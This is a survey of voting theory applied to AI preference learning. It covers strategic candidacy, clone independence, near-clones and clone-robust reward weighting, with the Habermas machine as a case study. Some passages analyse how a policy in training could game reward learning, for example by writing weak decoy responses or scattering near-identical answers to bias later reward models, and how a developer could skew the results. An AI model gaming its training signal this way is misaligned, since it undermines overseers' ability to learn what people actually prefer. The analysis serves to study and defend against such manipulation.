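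Candidates who vote rank themselves first, so unanimity never applies when two or more of them vote. Dutta and colleagues therefore disregard a voting candidate's preference for itself when they check for unanimity, and they require directly that no loser's withdrawal changes the winner. Any rule that meets these conditions again has a dictator, who cannot be a candidate, so no rule meets them if all the voters are candidates.

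Some non-dictatorial rules satisfy the original, weaker form of stability. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (1998), in a draft of the same paper, describe one for three candidates who vote and a fourth voter who does not run. If two candidates run, the fourth voter chooses between them. If all three run, the fourth voter only sets the order in which the candidates vote on one another, two at a time.

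### Sets, lotteries and Condorcet winners

The theorem assumes a single winner, but allowing several does little to avoid its conclusion. In *Strategic candidacy for multivalued voting procedures*, Eraslan and McLennan (2004) allowed several winners and let voters be indifferent between candidates. They kept a weak unanimity condition and the strong form of stability, which ignores the candidates' own preferences. With three or more candidates, only serial dictatorships meet these conditions, in which one voter's favourites go through, a second voter narrows them down if there are several, and so on.

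In *Candidate stability and voting correspondences*, Rodríguez-Álvarez assumes that candidates compare sets of winners by expected utility. If candidates may hold any beliefs about who will be picked from a set, only dictatorial rules are both unanimous and stable. If they must treat the members of a set as equally likely to be picked, rules that return the favourites of two fixed voters also meet both conditions. More rules become possible when candidates have extreme attitudes to risk.

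A rule can also choose by lottery. Rodríguez-Álvarez (2006), in *Candidate stability and probabilistic voting procedures*, proves that if no candidate can ever gain by withdrawing from any slate, the only unanimous rules are random dictatorships. These draw one voter with fixed probabilities and elect that voter's favourite. In the plurality example, drawing each voter with equal probability gives A a 45% chance, B 40% and C 15%. If C withdraws, it cannot gain, because its 15% passes to B and A's chance stays the same. However, A is the most likely winner even though it loses head-to-head to both B and C.

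Requiring stability at only some slates restricts a rule less. According to a conference abstract by Rodríguez-Álvarez (2002), a rule that is stable on a full slate of four or more candidates must still match a random dictatorship once a candidate withdraws, but it has more freedom when all the candidates are running.

Restricting voters' preferences is a better way to avoid this problem. Suppose there is a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every rival head-to-head, and the rule always elects it. It then wins no matter which rivals run, so it has no reason to withdraw. Lang and colleagues prove that a set of running candidates is then an equilibrium exactly when it includes the Condorcet winner, and that even a group of candidates acting together cannot gain by changing their decisions. In the plurality example, B is the Condorcet winner, so C's decision would not affect the result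 under such a rule.

Single-peaked preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner when the number of voters is odd. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed along a line, for instance from left to right, so that each voter likes them less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. This is harder to assume when a model generates the candidates, because it has to hold for everything the model might write. A new response that is better in some respect unrelated to that line can break the pattern and create a majority cycle.

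### Equilibria of entry decisions

The set of candidates may stabilize even if some would rather not run. In *New Results on Equilibria in Strategic Candidacy*, Lang, Maudet and colleagues (2013) studied which voting rules guarantee an equilibrium, a set of runners that no member wants to leave and no other candidate wants to join. They assume that candidates rank themselves first, care only about who wins and know who would win from each possible slate. The 2025 paper extends the analysis and also examines whether some equilibrium has the same winner as when everyone runs.

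With an odd number of voters, the guarantees extend to the following numbers of potential candidates:

| Rule | Some equilibrium exists | Some equilibrium elects the original winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | up to 3 | up to 2 |
| Veto (fewest last places wins) | up to 3 | up to 2 |
| Instant-runoff voting | up to 3 | up to 3 |
| Borda count | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Maximin (best worst head-to-head result wins) | up to 4 | up to 3 |
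| Copeland's rule | any number | any number |

The plurality example explains the first row. A wins when all three run, but would lose to either B or C head to head. If C prefers B to A, C withdraws and B wins. A could otherwise win only by running alone, and B would then enter and win, so A wins in no equilibrium. For three candidates and rules that elect any candidate with an outright majority of first places, Lang and colleagues prove that the original winner always wins in some equilibrium if and only if the rule never elects a candidate who loses to both others head to head.

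Withdrawals can also change the winner under the Borda count, which reward learning reproduces. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, seven voters rank four candidates BDAC, CDAB, CDBA, ACBD, DACB, BCDA and ABCD. C wins with 12 points, and the others have 10 each. If D withdraws, A wins with 8 points to C's 7 and B's 6, so D will withdraw if it prefers A to C.

The proof for Copeland's rule constructs an equilibrium. Let w be the original winner on the full slate, with ties broken by a fixed order of priority, and let q be the number of candidates that w beats. Suppose only w and those q candidates run. Since w beats all of them, it wins, and it would still win if any of them left. If an outsider z joins, z beats w, but w still has q wins. Every other runner loses to w, so it has at most q − 1 wins among the original runners and one more if it beats z, for a total of at most q. z can't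 have more than q wins either, because it would then have finished ahead of w on the full slate. Any candidate that ties with w, including z, also has at least q wins on the full slate. Since w won there, it has priority over that candidate and wins again.

In the 23-voter cycle from the first section, each candidate wins one contest, and an alphabetical tie-break elects A. If all three run, B can withdraw and let C beat A. But if only A and B run, A wins, and neither B nor C can change that. A still wins if B withdraws, and if C enters, the three-way tie returns and the tie-break elects A again.

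This guarantee has limits. Lang and colleagues give a five-candidate example under Copeland's rule in which all the candidates start in the race, then withdraw or re-enter one at a time, each to its own advantage. No sequence of these moves reaches an equilibrium that elects the original winner. Lang and colleagues also prove that, even with three candidates, almost no common rule guarantees an equilibrium in which no group of candidates can gain by entering or withdrawing together.

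An equilibrium can also be bad for the voters. In the 1998 draft, Dutta and colleagues study successive elimination, in which candidates face each other in a set order, the loser of each vote drops out, and voters look ahead to later rounds. In one example, three voters rank the candidates CDAB, DABC and BCDA. Suppose C faces A, the winner faces B, and D, if it runs, faces the winner of that vote. Without D, C would lose to B in the final round, whereas A would beat B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, so they keep A in the first round, and A wins. If D runs, it would beat A or B in the final round but lose to C. Two of the three prefer C to D, so they keep C, and C wins.

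Suppose candidates B and D both prefer A to C. D stays out because C would win if it entered, and B stays in because C would beat A if it withdrew. A then wins in equilibrium, although every voter prefers D to A.

### Parties that pick one nominee

In 2016, Faliszewski and colleagues introduced two problems about elections in which each party has several potential candidates but may enter only one. The possible president problem is to decide whether a party can win for some choice of nominees by the others, and the necessary president problem is to decide whether a given nominee wins whomever the other parties nominate.

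*Computing Equilibrium Nominations in Presidential Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaźmierowski and colleagues, 2025) treats nomination under plurality as a game in which each party cares only whether its own nominee wins. If preferences are single-peaked and all voters also place the parties in the same order along a line, an equilibrium always exists with up to three parties. With four parties, an equilibrium may not exist, even if each party has at most two possible nominees.

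Much of the work in 2026 concerned how hard these questions are to answer. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (Cechlárová and Schlotter, 2026) shows that a computer can quickly check whether a nominee is safe under the Borda count, maximin and Copeland's rule. For plurality and Ranked Pairs, the problem is coNP-complete even when parties have at most two candidates each, so no known method is fast in every case. *Navigating the Complexity Landscape of Nominee Selection in Schulze Voting* (2026) builds on similar hardness results for the Schulze method, another rule based on head-to-head majorities. *The Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Primary Elections* (2026) studies parties that choose nominees through primaries and finds that holding the primaries in several stages makes the strategic problem more complex.

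This kind of computational hardness is weak protection against manipulation. With few parties, a computer can try every combination of nominees. The Borda count lacks even this protection, because the gap between two nominees' scores is a sum with one term for each other nominee. To test nominee p against a rival q, it is enough to assume that each remaining party nominates the member that helps q most relative to p. Each party's choice affects only its own term, so there is no need to search through combinations.

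### Whose preferences decide which AI candidates enter

The theorem assumes that candidates care who wins if they lose. A company with one model on a leaderboard may care only whether that model comes first, in which case it has nothing to gain by withdrawing, whatever the rule. *Project Submission Games in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) similarly distinguishes people who propose projects for public funding, who value only their own projects, from candidates in the usual model, who also care how the others do.

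The problem returns when a company owns several models, because it may enter or withdraw one to benefit another. It may also enter a weak model to benefit that model itself. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out that a model with no chance of leading overall may still lead a narrower ranking, such as one for open-weight models. Its entry can affect the overall ranking even if the company didn't intend it to.

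A developer who chooses which models supply the responses for comparison is more like an official who draws up the ballot. Voting theorists call this control by adding or deleting candidates. Lang and colleagues distinguish it from consenting control, where any candidate that is added or removed must prefer the new winner to the old one. Responses have no preferences, so the developer has the ordinary kind of control, which is stronger because it doesn't require the candidates' consent.

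Much of the theorem still applies to such a developer. The first step of the proof turns candidate stability into the condition that removing a loser never changes the winner, which does not involve the candidates' preferences. Under the other premises, only dictatorial rules meet this condition. So under any non-dictatorial unanimous rule that picks a single winner, a developer can, for some preferences, change the result by leaving one losing response out of the full slate.

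Some of those other premises do not hold in RLHF. A reward model that generalizes also learns from comparisons of texts outside the slate, so the result depends on more than people's preferences over the slate. Linear reward models can violate unanimity. RLHF usually produces a policy, which is a lottery over responses, so Rodríguez-Álvarez's results on lotteries are more relevant than the single-winner theorem. But breaking these premises does not necessarily make a rule safe from manipulation. Standard reward learning is not a random dictatorship, and the mix of samples can change its result.

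Such a developer could easily make a Borda count favour red over blue by adding responses like green, against which red does better than blue. A developer can also skew the count by accident, by taking comparison responses from whichever models are at hand.

A policy in training does not rank the possible winners, but training selects for high reward. In principle, this could produce a policy that acts like a strategic candidate, writing weak responses to make its other responses look better. Standard RLHF does little to encourage this because the reward model is fixed while the policy trains. In the colour example, writing green more often does not raise red's reward, and it lowers the policy's average reward. Green can affect only the next reward model, and the current update gives no credit for that. Training therefore made green rarer, even though red's lead depended on it.

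Scoring each response by its win rate against the policy's own samples would not create this incentive either. In every pair, one response's gain is the other's loss, so the average is always one half:

Σ_y D(y) · B(y) = 1/2.

Weak responses raise the scores of the others, but their own low scores lower this average by just as much. The incentive could arise if only the winning response's score counted, or if a developer ran several complete training cycles, each with new comparisons, and kept the policy with the highest final score. Repeated training of this kind might select a policy whose early samples happened to tilt the later comparisons in its favour, although neither the policy nor its responses had any preference about the outcome.

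### One owner with many candidates

Suppose B and C in the plurality example both rank A last. With all three running, A wins, and either B or C could stop this by withdrawing. But if both withdraw, A wins unopposed. In one equilibrium A and B run and B wins, and in another A and C run and C wins. Independent candidates have to settle which of them withdraws, whereas a company that owned both B and C would withdraw one. A company that owned A and C would enter both, since C takes from B the votes that would have beaten A.

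Common ownership also changes what the theorem can establish, because its proof relies on candidates being free to rank the others in any order, and candidates with the same owner can be expected to prefer one another to outsiders. This restriction can remove the incentive to withdraw. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) shows that if candidates' preferences follow the clone structure, running is always a best choice under a rule that is independent of clones.

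An owner can also enter or withdraw many candidates at once, so stability against single withdrawals gives little assurance. This makes Lang and colleagues' negative results about groups of candidates more relevant. But their model has a finite list of potential candidates, each of which can only run or stay out. A company with a language model can add to that list at any time, including after seeing how people voted.

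## Copies and near-copies of a candidate

The easiest candidate to add to a slate is a copy of one already there. A party can nominate a second politician with the same platform, and a language model can reword an answer it has already given. The copy may hurt the original, help it or make no difference, depending on the voting rule.

*Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) defines copies precisely. Two or more candidates, but not the whole slate, are clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them or level with one of them. Clones are therefore next to one another in every ranking, though voters may disagree about their order. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether a member of its set wins or whether any particular candidate outside the set wins.

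### Vote splitting and its opposite

Tideman's first example is an election for class treasurer in which he ran at age 12 against a girl named Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If the two girls' supporters all ranked the other girl second, Michelle and Charlotte were clones, and Michelle would have won by 23 to 13 without Charlotte. Clones split their supporters' votes under plurality rule, so adding a copy of a candidate helps that candidate's opponents.

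The Borda count has the opposite fault. Suppose 55 voters rank A over B and 45 rank B over A, so A wins. B's side then enters B′, a copy that everyone ranks just below B.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 55 | A, B, B′ |
| 45 | B, B′, A |

B now wins with 145 points to A's 110 and B′'s 45, although 55 of the 100 voters still prefer A. Adding the copy gives B one more point from every voter, but gives A one more point from only 55.

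A's side can respond with copies of its own. If the ballot has *a* versions of A and *b* versions of B, and everyone ranks each side's versions in the same order, the best A leads the best B by 55*a* − 45*b* points. A leads by 10 points with one version each, trails by 35 when B's side adds a copy, and leads by 20 when A's side adds one too. The result therefore depends on how many versions each side can enter, and B's side wins whenever it has more than 11 for every 9 of A's.

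In reward learning, a copy's share of the samples plays the same role. By the formula for Borda scores under a comparison distribution D, A's score exceeds B's by 0.05 − 0.5 · D(B′), so B overtakes A once B′ makes up more than 10% of the samples. This happens only because everyone prefers B to B′. If people were evenly split between them, the copy would have no effect here, because there would be only two kinds of response.

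### Rules that ignore exact clones

Tideman proved that instant-runoff voting is independent of clones. When the rule removes a clone, that clone's votes pass to any remaining clones, because they come next on those ballots. Once only one clone is left, it has exactly the votes it would have had if the others had never run.

Tideman also introduced Ranked Pairs, which accepts majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. He proved that it is independent of clones except in certain ties, and conjectured that the ties made no difference. In *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, Zavist and Tideman (1989) found that Ranked Pairs fails to be independent of clones in a small set of cases, and added a tie-breaking rule that corrects this.

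Most other rules fail. Adding a single copy doesn't change the result under maximin, but adding a larger set of clones can. Copeland's rule, which had the best guarantees for candidates' entry decisions, fails even with one copy. In the 23-voter cycle, it elects A on an alphabetical tie-break. If we add a copy of C that every voter ranks just below C, B beats both versions of C, and C beats A and the copy. B and C now have two wins each, A still has one, and B wins the tie-break.

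The Schulze method passes this test. It compares candidates through chains of majorities, and a chain's strength is the margin of its narrowest majority. In the 23-voter profile, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three and C beats A by seven. The chain from B to A goes through C and has strength three, while the chain from A to B has strength one, so B ranks above A. The chain from B to C also has strength three, and the chain back, through A, has strength one, so B ranks above C too and wins.

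Now add a copy, B′, that every voter ranks just below B, so B and B′ have the same margins against A and C. Any chain that goes through B can go through B′ instead without changing its strength. A chain that uses both, such as A–B–B′–C, is no stronger than A–B–C, because an extra link can't raise the minimum margin. The comparison between A and C therefore stays the same, and B and B′ each compare with A and C as B did before. Either B or B′ must then win, and B does because it beats B′ by 23 votes.

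*The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) gives the general proof. Independence of clones does not protect against every spoiler, however. C loses in the 23-voter profile, but A would win if C withdrew. *Split Cycle* (2020) shows that the Schulze method, which it calls Beat Path, also violates a separate condition called immunity to spoilers.

### Stronger forms of independence

Composition consistency specifies which clone should win, which independence of clones does not. It requires the rule to treat each set of clones as a single candidate, find the winning set, and then choose within that set by applying the rule to its members alone.

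Instant-runoff voting fails this stronger test. Suppose 25 voters rank the candidates A > A′ > B, 30 rank them A′ > A > B, and 45 rank them B > A > A′. A drops out first, its votes go to A′, and A′ beats B by 55 to 45. One of the clones wins, as it should, but 70 of the 100 voters prefer A to A′. If A and A′ were two versions of the same answer, instant-runoff voting would choose the version most voters like less.

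In *Obvious Independence of Clones*, Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2022) consider whether the people involved can see that a rule ignores clones. A candidate who does not understand or trust the proof of this may still withdraw for fear of splitting the vote. Berker and colleagues imagine an observer who can read a full record of the count but do only a small, fixed amount of calculation. Instant-runoff voting and Ranked Pairs can proceed in steps that let this observer see that clones make no difference. They prove that this is impossible for the Schulze method, which has to find the strongest chains before comparing candidates.

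### Near-clones in elections

Language models rarely write exactly the same text twice. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few kinds of answer, with many versions of each that differ in wording, order or length. The number of versions on the slate depends on how developers sample and filter responses as well as on what people prefer.

*Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) defines two measures of how close two candidates are to being clones. The first, α, is the share of voters who do not rank the two next to each other. The second, β, is the average number of other candidates that voters place between them. If one voter in ten puts 98 candidates between two candidates that everyone else ranks next to each other, α is 0.1 but β is 9.8. With three candidates, the two measures are always equal. In the 23-voter profile,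 only the four voters who rank C, A, B separate B from C, so both measures are about 0.17.

The strict version of independence requires that, whichever near-clone is removed, the remaining one wins if either won before, and any outsider who won before still wins. A weaker version requires this for the removal of at least one of the two. In the 23-voter profile, the Schulze method elects B. If B is removed, C wins, so the pair still wins, but if C is removed, A wins. The method therefore meets the weaker condition for this pair but not the strict one.

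Delemazure proves that no rule that follows the majority when only two candidates run can satisfy the strict version, however small α or β is. Suppose 500 voters rank A, B, C, another 500 rank C, B, A, and one ranks A, C, B. Then B and C are exact clones, and only one voter in 1,001 separates A from B.

- If A wins, B should win when A leaves, but C beats B by 501 to 500.
- If B wins, C should win when B leaves, but A beats C by 501 to 500.
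- If C wins, B should win when C leaves, but A beats B by 501 to 500.

The other 1,000 voters cancel one another out, which leaves the one voter who separates A from B to decide every contest.

With four or more candidates, instant-runoff voting, Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method fail the weaker version too, however close the near-clones are. One of Delemazure's profiles for instant-runoff voting, scaled to 4,005 voters, looks like this:

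| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | A, B, C, D |
| 1,000 | B, A, C, D |
| 1,000 | D, A, B, C |
| 1,001 | C, D, A, B |
| 2 | A, D, B, C |
| 2 | B, D, A, C |

Only the last four voters rank another candidate between A and B. When all four candidates run, D has the fewest first places and drops out, and A wins. If A does not run, two of its votes go to D instead of B. D then has 1,002 votes to C's 1,001, so C drops out first and its votes go to D, who beats B by 2,003 to 2,002. D also wins by the same numbers if B does not run, so A wins only if B, its near-clone, runs too.

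Delemazure uses another profile for Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method. In it, A beats B by a huge margin, B beats C by 12 votes, and C beats A by eight. A wins when all four candidates run, C wins if B is removed, and D wins if A is removed. Exactly 13 voters separate A from B regardless of the size of the electorate, so their share shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. Delemazure leaves open whether any sensible rule for four or more candidates can satisfy either version.

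The results are better with three candidates. As long as the rule produces a single winner, instant-runoff voting satisfies the weaker version when at most a third of voters separate the two near-clones. Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method satisfy it no matter how many voters separate them. For these two rules, the result extends to elections with more candidates if the number of voters is odd and some group of at most three candidates beats every candidate outside it head-to-head. Elections with many voters usually meet the second condition, because most have a Condorcet winner.

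### Scottish councils, group statements and figure skating

Delemazure looked for near-clones in three collections of real rankings. The first covers 1,070 local elections in Scotland, where parties often nominate several candidates. In the complete rankings, none of these elections had exact clones. In the average election, 24% of voters separated the closest pair of candidates. Of the pairs separated by at most a fifth of voters, 99.4% were from the same party.

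The second collection has 2,581 groups, each with five people who ranked four statements. A language model wrote the statements from the participants' opinions, as part of the work on the Habermas machine. Exact clones appeared in 36.5% of these groups, compared with 17.3% when Delemazure generated the rankings at random. Part of the difference arises because many groups agreed on nearly the whole ranking.

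The table shows how often removing either member of a pair left the result unchanged in the strict sense. Near-clones are pairs that some voters, but at most a fifth of voters, separate.

| Rule | Statements, exact clones | Statements, near-clones | Scotland, near-clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 100% | 85% | 94% |
| Ranked Pairs | 100% | 83% | 94% |
| Borda count | 91% | 71% | 84% |
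| Plurality | 91% | 73% | 84% |

The third collection comes from 48 figure skating competitions with seven to nine judges each. Nearly half of the competitions had exact clones, but removing a clone or near-clone never changed the result under any of the four rules, since there was usually a clear winner.

Rules that ignore exact clones therefore also work better in practice with near-clones, although no guarantee covers near-clones. The figures for the group statements are the most relevant to language models but also the weakest. With only five voters, a near-clone in the table is a pair that exactly one voter separates, and that voter was enough to change the result about one time in six.

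The weaker condition held for at least 90% of all pairs under every rule, including pairs that were nothing like clones. Delemazure concludes that the condition may be too weak to mean much in practice. None of these data come from someone trying to exploit the rule, but a developer that could generate many candidates and predict the votes could search for the rare slates on which it fails.

### Near-copies in reward learning

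Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define near-copies by their text instead of by how people rank them. Each response has an embedding, a list of numbers computed from the text that places it as a point in space, usually close to similar texts. A reward-learning method is robust to approximate clones if, for every slate and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response within ε of an existing one

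- changes no existing reward by more than δ, and
- gives the new response a reward within δ of the one it resembles.

The definition assumes enough comparisons to know the true win rate for every pair. It also protects the rewards of all responses, whereas Tideman's condition protects only the result.

Standard reward learning fails this test even when the copy is exact. In Procaccia and colleagues' example, 40% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another 30% rank them C, A, B, and the remaining 30% rank them B, C, A. Their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so people sometimes choose the response they like less. Overall, 64% of choices favour A over B, 64% favour B over C, and 55% favour C over A. Adding up each response's win rates, with a half for the comparison with itself, gives these totals:

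| Response | Original slate | With an exact copy of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| B | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| C | 1.41 | 1.91 |

B does better against C than A does, so the copy adds 0.64 to B's total but only 0.45 to A's, and B overtakes A. If D(C) is C's share of the samples, A's Borda score exceeds B's by about 0.14 − 0.33 · D(C), so B leads once C makes up more than about 42% of the samples. Since the order changes when the copy is at distance zero, no ε is small enough to satisfy the definition.

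Developers can find and merge exact copies before training. Near-copies are harder to merge because developers must choose a cut-off for how similar two responses have to be. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) discusses a similar problem on social media, where platforms try to detect accounts that coordinate to make an opinion look popular. It argues that removing accounts above a similarity threshold is sensitive to the choice of threshold and to borderline cases, and proposes discounting near-duplicate content gradually instead.

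### Weighting responses by the space around them

Procaccia and colleagues also discount gradually. Let S be the space of all possible responses, represented by their embeddings. The weight w(y) of an observed response is the share of S that lies closer to y than to any other observed response. A response in a crowded region has a small weight, and an isolated one has a large weight. The method then minimizes

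L(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z w(y) · w(z) · P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (μ/2) · Σ_y w(y) · r(y)²,

where μ > 0 sets the strength of a penalty that keeps the rewards finite. Procaccia and colleagues call this the weighted maximum likelihood estimate. If all the weights are equal, it gives the same rewards as the standard method with a suitably scaled penalty.

The learned rewards rank responses by a weighted Borda score:

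B_w(y) = Σ_z w(z) · P(y ≻ z).

This is the ordinary Borda score with weights in place of sampling shares. A competitor's influence depends on how much of the space it represents rather than how often the model writes it. In the example with A, B and C, if each response has a weight of one third and C splits its third with its copy, A stays ahead of B.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with a unit square. Responses at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) reduces the first two weights slightly, to about 0.34 and 0.24. The near-copy gets 0.395 and the original drops to 0.025, because the near-copy lies between the original and most of the region the original had represented. Together they have 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone.

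**Theorem.** Suppose there is a constant K such that every annotator's rewards for any two responses differ by at most K times the distance between the responses' embeddings. Then the weighted method is robust to approximate clones.

This smoothness assumption, Lipschitz continuity, means that responses with nearby embeddings have similar win rates. The proof moves from the old slate to the new one in three steps. First, it gives the original response the combined weight that the original and the near-copy will have. For a near-copy at distance ε, this changes every weight by order ε and every reward by at most order √ε. Next, it splits the combined weight between the original and an exact copy, which changes no rewards. Finally, it replaces the exact copy's win rates with those of the near-copy. The smoothness assumption keeps this change small, and the rewards again change by at most order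 √ε.

The theorem covers one new response at a time, and how close that response must be to an existing one depends on the slate. The proof's bound on the change in rewards loosens as the smallest weight shrinks. Near-copies can make weights very small, as the drop from 0.375 to 0.025 shows, so the theorem gives less assurance about a policy that keeps adding them.

Robustness to copies also doesn't make the rewards equal to people's average utilities. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this from pairwise choices. If everyone's utility is 0.69 higher for one response than for another, a third of choices go to the second response. Choices split the same way if half the people favour the first response by 6.9 and the other half favour the second by 0.69, although the average gap is then about 3.1 instead of 0.69.

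### The Paris experiment

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's model GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions, each with a focus on romance, art or food, and also played the annotators. The simulated population had three types:

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
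| 30% | food | romance | art |
| 30% | art | food | romance |

The first dataset contained 1,000 comparisons between descriptions whose topics were chosen at random from three. The second, also with 1,000 comparisons, added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, which raised the share of descriptions about food or restaurants from a third to about half. Procaccia and colleagues trained small neural networks on embeddings of the texts and averaged the results over 20 runs.

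Under standard reward learning, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. This is the same reversal as in the earlier example, with romance as A, art as B and food as C. Under the weighted method, each topic's average reward was roughly the same in both datasets. To estimate the weights, Procaccia and colleagues drew 100,000 random points from a cube in the embedding space and assigned each to the nearest description. The method remained robust when they used a region closer to the actual texts.

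The experiment goes beyond the theorem in one respect, because each description appeared in only one comparison and the networks had to generalize. But it used only one prompt, and the simulated annotators' tastes matched the theoretical counterexample. Procaccia and colleagues say the experiment does not show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris might not fall into such distinct categories.

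### Same substance, distant embeddings

Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only for a particular embedding, distance and reference space. Designers still have to decide when two responses count as close, although they no longer have to detect duplicates.

Berriaud (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, requires such weights to treat elements symmetrically, change continuously and make similar elements share weight, and proposes a general method for constructing them in Euclidean space. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* extends the approach to arbitrary distances, though designers still have to choose which distance to use.

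A policy could defeat the weighting by writing responses that are far apart in the embedding but the same in substance. In the example where A, B and C have equal weights, the policy might also start to write C as a table or in another language. If the embedding places this version far from the first, it gets its own region. If the two versions together cover half the space, A's lead of 0.14 − 0.33 · w(C) becomes negative and B overtakes A, as it did under the standard method. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply here because the new response is not within ε of the old one.

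Under weighting, an answer therefore gains influence by having versions scattered across the space. Even a few of these can count for a great deal, while a thousand paraphrases in one small region may count for little more than a single response.

As with weak responses such as green, standard training does little to reward a policy for scattering its answers to bias later comparisons. But if a developer rewarded variety and measured it by distance in the same embedding, training would favour distant versions of the same answer. A developer that supplies the comparison responses could also scatter them deliberately. The Paris experiment does not test this case, because its added descriptions of restaurants were close enough to those of food for the weighting to work.

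The weighted method can also make the opposite error and treat different responses as near-copies. Two medical answers that differ by one digit in a dose may have almost identical embeddings. The method still scores each answer separately, but makes them share the influence of one response. If people's judgments change sharply between the two, the constant K in the theorem must be very large, and the guarantee then covers only responses that are closer together than these.

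Isolated responses can also gain too much influence. In the colour example, red leads blue whenever green's weight exceeds 20%. If the three colours occupy equal regions, red wins both before and after training, even though blue is the Condorcet winner and green becomes less common. The result no longer changes between rounds, but it now depends on how much space green occupies. Whether green should lose influence as it becomes rarer is a separate question.

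An alternative is to judge closeness by people's preferences, as Tideman's definition and Delemazure's measures do. If voters ranked the table version of C next to the original, the two would count as near-clones wherever the embedding placed them. But two very different answers would also count as clones if people happened to rank them together. This approach requires many judgments of each response, and reward datasets often contain only one. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping responses by common features and comparing the groups, which gives more judgments per group but again depends on the choice of features.

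### Giving weight to comparisons between near-copies

Near-copies cause a different problem for linear reward models, which can reverse a unanimous preference between two similar responses. Hollender and Kraiczy show that any finite Bradley-Terry fit respects unanimity when there are two features, three responses that do not lie on a line, and comparisons of every pair. They also show that adding a near-copy of just one response can break this guarantee.

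Robustness to approximate clones does not rule this out, because it requires the original and its near-copy to have similar rewards but allows either to be higher. The weighted method may make a reversal more likely in a linear model, because it multiplies the loss from each comparison by both responses' weights. When both weights are small, the comparison between the near-copies has even less influence on the fit than it would without weighting.

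Hollender and Kraiczy's own remedy works in the opposite direction. It includes scaling the feature differences between compared responses to the same length, which gives a comparison between near-copies as much influence as one between very different responses. This makes sense if one of the near-copies gives a wrong dose, but if they differ only in style, it lets trivial preferences shape the whole reward model, and the distance between embeddings cannot distinguish the two cases.

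Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether an embedding space has any meaningful reference measure, a justified way to decide how much each region should count. Procaccia and colleagues use volume, but the volume a set of answers occupies depends on both how the embedding model was built and how different the answers seem to the people judging them. Hollender and Kraiczy do not prove a new result about robustness to clones, and they leave methods for reweighting comparisons to future work.

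## Whether the number of similar options should matter

Suppose a language model gives nearly the same answer to a prompt 99 times out of 100 and a very different one once. Under a voting rule that is independent of clones, the 99 similar answers count no more than one of them would. The argument for such a rule is that repetition depends on the model's training and settings rather than on what voters want. Chooi and colleagues argue that a fair rule must consider how often the model gives each answer, because an option it rarely writes is probably a fringe one, which a small group should be able to reject. Their main example is the Habermas machine, whose designers chose a clone-independent rule so that similar statements would not split the vote.

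### The Habermas machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that writes statements for a divided group to endorse. About five people consider a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each privately writes a short opinion. A 70-billion-parameter language model drafts 16 group statements from these opinions. A smaller reward model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the Schulze method picks a winner from the predicted rankings.

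The machine repeats this process to produce four finalists. The participants rank these themselves, and the Schulze method again picks the winner. The participants then critique the winner, and the machine uses their critiques to produce revised statements in the same way. After ranking the revisions, participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one of them, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator. The mediator was a randomly chosen group member, not a professional, who could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. This experiment had no critique stage.

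In three other sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. Deliberation also brought members of each group closer together. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in the first set the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, representative of the UK population, produced similar results.

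Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much influence minorities had on the text, using embeddings to place each opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight rose from 0.29 in the original statements to 0.36 after the critiques. Chooi and colleagues reply that these are averages, so no particular minority is guaranteed that much influence. A statement's position on this line also doesn't show whether the minority could accept it.

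### Ninety-nine neutral statements and one insult

Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. Suppose a sample contains 99 neutral statements, which voters see as interchangeable, and one insult, which 51 of 100 voters prefer to the neutral statements. The insult beats each neutral statement by 51 to 49, so the Schulze method elects the insult. Because the method is independent of clones, it would do so however many neutral statements the sample contained.

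But the clones don't cause this result, since the insult would still win by 51 to 49 if the slate had only one neutral statement. The example is therefore an objection to majority rule as much as to independence of clones. Someone who considers repetition an accident could agree that the minority needs protection but want to provide it another way, such as by removing insults before the vote. Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee that doesn't require anyone to decide which statements are insulting.

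### The proportional veto core

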